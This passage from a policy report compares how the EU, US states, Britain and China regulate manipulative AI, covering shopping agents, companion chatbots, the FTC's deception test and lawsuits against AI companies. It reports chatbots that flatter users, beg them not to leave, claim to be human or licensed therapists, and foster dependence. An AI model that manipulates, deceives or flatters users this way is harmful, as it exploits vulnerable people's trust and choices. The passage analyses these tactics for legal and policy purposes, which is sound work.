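The proposal's most detailed rules on AI concern agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would require such an agent to let users choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only certain ones (such as those above a set price) or none. Users could change this choice at any time.

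An agent would have to disclose if its provider was paid for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest, and ask the user for confirmation, even if the user had chosen full autonomy. For example, a shopping agent whose provider earned a commission on a joint supplement couldn't buy it without asking the user. Companies would have a reason to avoid commissions, because an agent without conflicts of interest could act without interrupting its user.

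Asking the user for confirmation may not help much if the agent has already persuaded them, just as "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the e-book experiment. Article 26 also excludes financial services and wouldn't apply to a chatbot that recommends a product but can't buy it. The general rules on misleading practices and dark patterns should still cover such a chatbot when a business uses it to deal with consumers.

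#### Supporters and critics

The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including the value of wasted time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, cites this figure and welcomes the new bans, but criticises the proposal for leaving users to do too much to protect themselves. That criticism applies well to the off switch but much less to the blacklist, which requires nothing from users.

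*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, by Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), is also broadly supportive. The four academics see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

Before the proposal came out, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that a new law would duplicate existing ones, which already address manipulative design, false urgency and addictive features. By contrast, the DSA Observatory (2026) wanted consumer law to cover every influence, design and interaction people encounter online, and to treat the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of a company's professional duties.

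The Commission's review partly supports both sides. It found that existing consumer laws were still relevant and necessary, but had gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses. DIGITALEUROPE is right that a false deadline can already be illegal, but under a specific ban, authorities would not have to prove each time that the deadline was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

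## Rules and enforcement in the United States, Britain and China

The United States has no federal ban on manipulative AI like the EU's. Its main rule is the much older Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce by any kind of seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. The test for deception doesn't require intent or serious harm, so it could cover some messages that the EU's ban would miss.

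### The American test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out the test in a policy statement addressed to Congress. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
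3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

The walking coach's false "You are nearly at your goal" clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third, materiality, is less certain. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health are material. But most deception cases concern what a seller says to win a customer, and the coach's maker could argue that its message affected only an evening walk. The FTC could reply that feedback is the product, and that a user who believes she is doing well is more likely to renew her subscription.

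A company can't escape the FTC's deception test by showing that no person wrote the lie or that it was well meant. Intent matters mainly as evidence that a claim is material, which the FTC presumes if the seller knew or should have known the claim was false. The FTC treats consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. The EU guidelines describe a chatbot that secretly helps people to stop smoking, which escapes the European ban because it does no serious harm, but that defence wouldn't work under the FTC's test.

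Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 statement on deception, a disclaimer doesn't necessarily correct a misleading message, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth.

The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since their sellers depend on repeat purchases and have little reason to lie. By that logic, the FTC should worry more about an AI coach's claims that users can't check, such as that their hearts are getting stronger.

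It is harder for the FTC to act against a message that manipulates without misleading. A chatbot asking "Leaving already?" creates no false belief, so the FTC would have to show that the message is unfair rather than deceptive. That requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, and a few extra minutes of chat would be unlikely to qualify. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

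### The Cleo AI settlement

In March 2025, the money app Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million to settle a case about its cash advances and subscriptions, not its chatbot's advice.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 "today" or "instantly", but first-time customers could get at most $100. Users learned the amount only after subscribing for $5.99 or $14.99 a month. Getting the money quickly cost another $3.99 to $9.99, and even then it might not arrive until the next day. One customer who had borrowed $25 complained of paying $3.99 on top of the $5.99 subscription, together 40% of the advance. Until late 2023, customers who still owed money couldn't cancel.

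AI had a minor part in this. Cleo used an AI system to score applicants. Just before they had to decide whether to pay, the company told them only that they were "eligible for an advance", not how much. Some versions of the sign-up screens mentioned the lower amounts and extra fees in small print, but the FTC argued that this didn't correct the impression the advertisements gave.

The settlement money was for refunds. The FTC said the proposed order would also bar Cleo from misleading customers about amounts and fees, and require it to make cancelling simple. Because Cleo settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

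The FTC could compare the advertised $250 with what customers received. Slanted advice from a chatbot would be much harder to prove, because every user has a different conversation and the company holds the records.

### Companion apps and the FTC

In January 2025, three campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) accuses Replika's maker, Luka, of deceptive design and of marketing aimed at vulnerable people. Encode, another of the groups, said Replika promised a girlfriend and therapist who would cure users' loneliness and treat their mental illness. Promises like these fit the deception test better than the chatbot's emotional style does, because the FTC can ask Luka for evidence that they are true.

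In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups filed *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), their complaint about chatbots posing as licensed therapists. Neither complaint obliged the FTC to act.

On 11 September 2025, the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots, focused on children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) reports that the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Luka did not receive one. The orders allow the FTC to study an industry without bringing a case.

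Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025) lists the FTC's questions, which cover how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could help settle whether anyone designed the replies, found in the audit of companion apps, that discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye.

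### What the state laws cover

State legislatures have written rules specifically for chatbots. These are some of the main ones:

| Law | Main rule | In force | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois therapy law | AI may not conduct therapy | August 2025 | State regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | Notice at the start and every three hours that the companion isn't human | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
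| California SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person could think the companion is human, and break reminders every three hours for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California AB 489 | AI may not imply that its health advice comes from a licensed professional | 1 January 2026 | Professional licensing boards |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notices, and limits on manipulating minors | 1 October 2026 unless a provision gives another date | Attorney general, and private individuals for the rules on minors |
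| Washington HB 2225 | Notices, a ban on claiming to be human, and limits on manipulating minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured users |

#### Notices and reminders

Critics of notices mainly object that they tell people what they already know. The British experiment on labels supports this criticism for adults who open a chat window. Repeating the notice every three hours may add little, since someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes each night will never see it repeated.

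Two of the newer rules are more useful. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after a Messenger chatbot told him it was real, needed that protection more than a line of text at the top of the chat.

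To keep notices from scrolling out of sight, Connecticut's law requires a company either to keep a written notice visible throughout or to repeat it hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The duty applies only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, so a confused user may get no notice if most people wouldn't need one.

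#### False credentials and AI therapy

California's AB 489 covers an AI coach that says "As a physiotherapist, I'd say your knee can take it." The law applies to companies that develop or deploy such systems, so a developer can't excuse the claim as a software error. This seems right, given the tests in which an AI with a neurosurgeon persona usually failed to disclose that it was AI.

Illinois law restricts what AI does as well as how it is presented. It bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients, even if the chatbot is identified as a machine. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, and the law exempts self-help materials.

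That ban protects people from a chatbot that encourages a dangerous urge, but it also takes help away from people who can't afford a therapist, like some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed. It is also unclear whether the ban covers an AI walking coach that talks a user through her guilt about missed walks, since this could be either encouragement or treatment.

#### Tactics that keep minors talking

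Washington's law comes closest to regulating the tactics themselves. If a company knows that a user is under 18, or aims its companion at minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship. The law lists eight:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- giving "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
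- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

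The fourth item precisely describes "Please don't leave, I need you!" But the law doesn't list curiosity hooks, the most effective tactic in the farewell experiment. A court might still include them, since the list isn't exhaustive and the ban on discouraging breaks is fairly broad. A company could argue, however, that a hook such as "one more thing" prolongs a conversation without prolonging an emotional relationship.

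The law could also apply to a walking coach, because it covers any chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. There are exceptions for some customer service bots, games, voice assistants and teaching tools. A coach could safely send a 15-year-old the reminder "Time for your walk", but "Come and tell me about your day" might not be safe under the law.

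Connecticut has similar limits, which apply if the company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so it may have to act on clues such as mentions of homework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says the law doesn't fully define terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence". California's SB 243 has no comparable limits on engagement tactics, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

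Users in Washington State can sue for their losses, and a court may award up to three times that amount, with the increase capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But the state's consumer law requires an injury to "business or property", which a teenager who paid for a subscription could show more easily than one who became dependent on a free app.

The protections against these eight tactics don't cover adults. A lonely 40-year-old man has a right to regular notices that his AI companion isn't human, but it may still send messages begging him to stay.

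### Florida's case against OpenAI

States can also use general consumer law. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit's ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state had opened a separate criminal investigation in April.

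The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) bases its deception claims on differences between OpenAI's marketing and what ChatGPT does. It says OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and as a trustworthy help with health, work and family businesses, without mentioning its mistakes. It then describes cases of dangerous advice, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. These are allegations, but they fit the usual test for deception well, because a court can compare the advertisements with known failures and then decide whether warnings inside the product were enough to correct the impression.

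The claims about dependence are harder to prove. The complaint cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have led people to use it more. Some of the complaint's other figures cover AI chatbots in general, so they can't show how much of the harm came from ChatGPT.

The complaint also calls sycophancy a "design feature". In its account of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI describes flattery as an unwanted result of training, which would weaken a claim that the company set out to flatter users. Florida may not need to prove intent, though. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which can apply under its consumer law if a company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, and OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong before the update came out.

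### Trading apps and conflicts of interest

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, proposed a rule on their use of predictive technology to guide investors. Firms would have had to check whether the technology put their own interests ahead of investors' interests, and to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect rather than just disclose it.

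Suppose a broker earns money on each trade, and its software learns to send whichever notification leads to the most trades. A rule against false statements wouldn't help if every notification were true. The SEC's proposal would have required the broker to change what the software learned from, much as a developer would by designing a better reward.

Opponents objected that the proposal covered almost any calculation that might influence an investor, even a spreadsheet. That was a fair criticism of the drafting, but a narrower definition could have addressed it. Instead, the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

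American brokers must still act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. But the withdrawal left a gap open, because a prize draw may not count as a recommendation, even if it gets customers to trade more, as one did in the British trading-app experiment.

### Britain's reliance on general duties

Britain regulates these apps mainly through broad duties that apply with or without AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whose researchers ran the trading-app experiment, has enforced a Consumer Duty since July 2023. The duty requires financial firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, help customers pursue their financial goals and monitor how customers fare.

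That last requirement suits software that learns. A firm whose notifications lead customers to trade more has to consider whether those customers are better off, even if every message is accurate. The FCA had already told trading apps in 2022 to review game-like features, and in 2025 it said it had no plans for extra rules on AI.

The drawback of a duty to avoid foreseeable harm is that designers can't tell from it how many notifications are too many. Customers also can't sue a firm just for breaching the duty, though they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

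For other apps, the main law is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase or contract. It also bans some practices outright, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Repeatedly advertising a joint supplement with the words "half-price offer ends tonight" would be illegal whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

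Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Britain can therefore impose large penalties for everyday deception without proving serious harm. The rules less clearly cover emotional pressure from a free AI companion, because an authority has to link the pressure to a consumer decision.

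### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional manipulation of adults. Five government departments issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

The measures cover AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025) covered emotional interaction whether or not it was continuing. The final rules don't cover a coach that only reports steps, but they probably cover one that comforts its user every evening. If that coach provides health services, it must also follow health regulations.

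Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the two bans most relevant to this report. Providers may not cater to users so much that they cause dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' rights and interests.

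Article 10 of the measures prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This could help a regulator who finds that a company rewarded its model for making users dependent. But few companies would write down such a goal, and it is unclear whether training a model to lengthen conversations counts as one.

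Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids it from obstructing her by continuing the interaction. The rule covers curiosity hooks as well as claims of loneliness, and it protects adults. But "Goodnight" may not count as a request to leave, especially if the provider has chosen a different keyword.

Other rules apply to particular users or situations:

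- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind.
- Users must know that they are talking to AI, and get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must remind her prominently that AI is producing the replies.
- Services need a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 a month.
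- Sensitive personal data from conversations may not go into training without separate consent, unless other laws allow it.

The fines go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. A large company could easily pay that, so the threat to suspend its service matters far more.

The Chinese academics Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures need clearer definitions and use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They want regulators to take mental condition into account. The measures give special protection to minors and older people, but a depressed 35-year-old may be in more danger from an AI companion than an older person who is not depressed.

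*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with the laws of New York and California. Xin describes the American approach as leaving the relationship to the user's choice, with legal intervention for extreme cases such as suicide, and the Chinese approach as building social values into the design. This contrast fits New York well but Washington less well, because Washington's list of banned tactics also regulates how a chatbot conducts a relationship, at least with minors.

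### Overreach, free speech and a patchwork of laws

Rules that do more than require notices could amount to a ban on offering chatbots to anyone under 18. DLA Piper (2026) warns that Connecticut's law may have this effect, because it seems to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers and developers can't reliably prevent a language model from producing particular replies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill partly out of the same concern, although that bill defined companion chatbots more narrowly.

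This objection is strongest against a law that requires companies to prevent every banned reply. It is weaker against Washington's requirement of "reasonable measures", which leaves room for occasional failures. The farewell audit found no manipulative tactics in Flourish's replies, which suggests that companies can at least control the most obvious ones.

Broad definitions may also cover products that few people would consider companions. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily fall under Washington's definition. If its shopping chatbot remembers personal details, such as a customer's dog, the company might then have to provide regular notices and a suicide protocol.

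In the United States, companies can also challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Misleading commercial speech has little protection, and governments can often require companies to disclose plain facts, so bans on false credentials and requirements for AI notices are fairly likely to survive a challenge. A ban on excessive praise is more vulnerable, because praise can be sincere and true. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling left the question open.

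China's measures show why the concern about speech is reasonable. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or spreads rumours. A regulator with the power to inspect AI companions for manipulation could also use it to look for dissent.

A company can satisfy several US states' reminder rules by using the shortest interval everywhere, but differences in what counts as a companion, or in how much a company must know about a user's age, are harder to reconcile. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that states have kept passing AI laws despite an order from President Trump intended to pre-empt or penalise burdensome ones. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could replace the state laws with a single national standard. If that standard required only a notice that the user is talking to AI, it would be cheap to follow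 but would remove the state rules that deal with manipulation.
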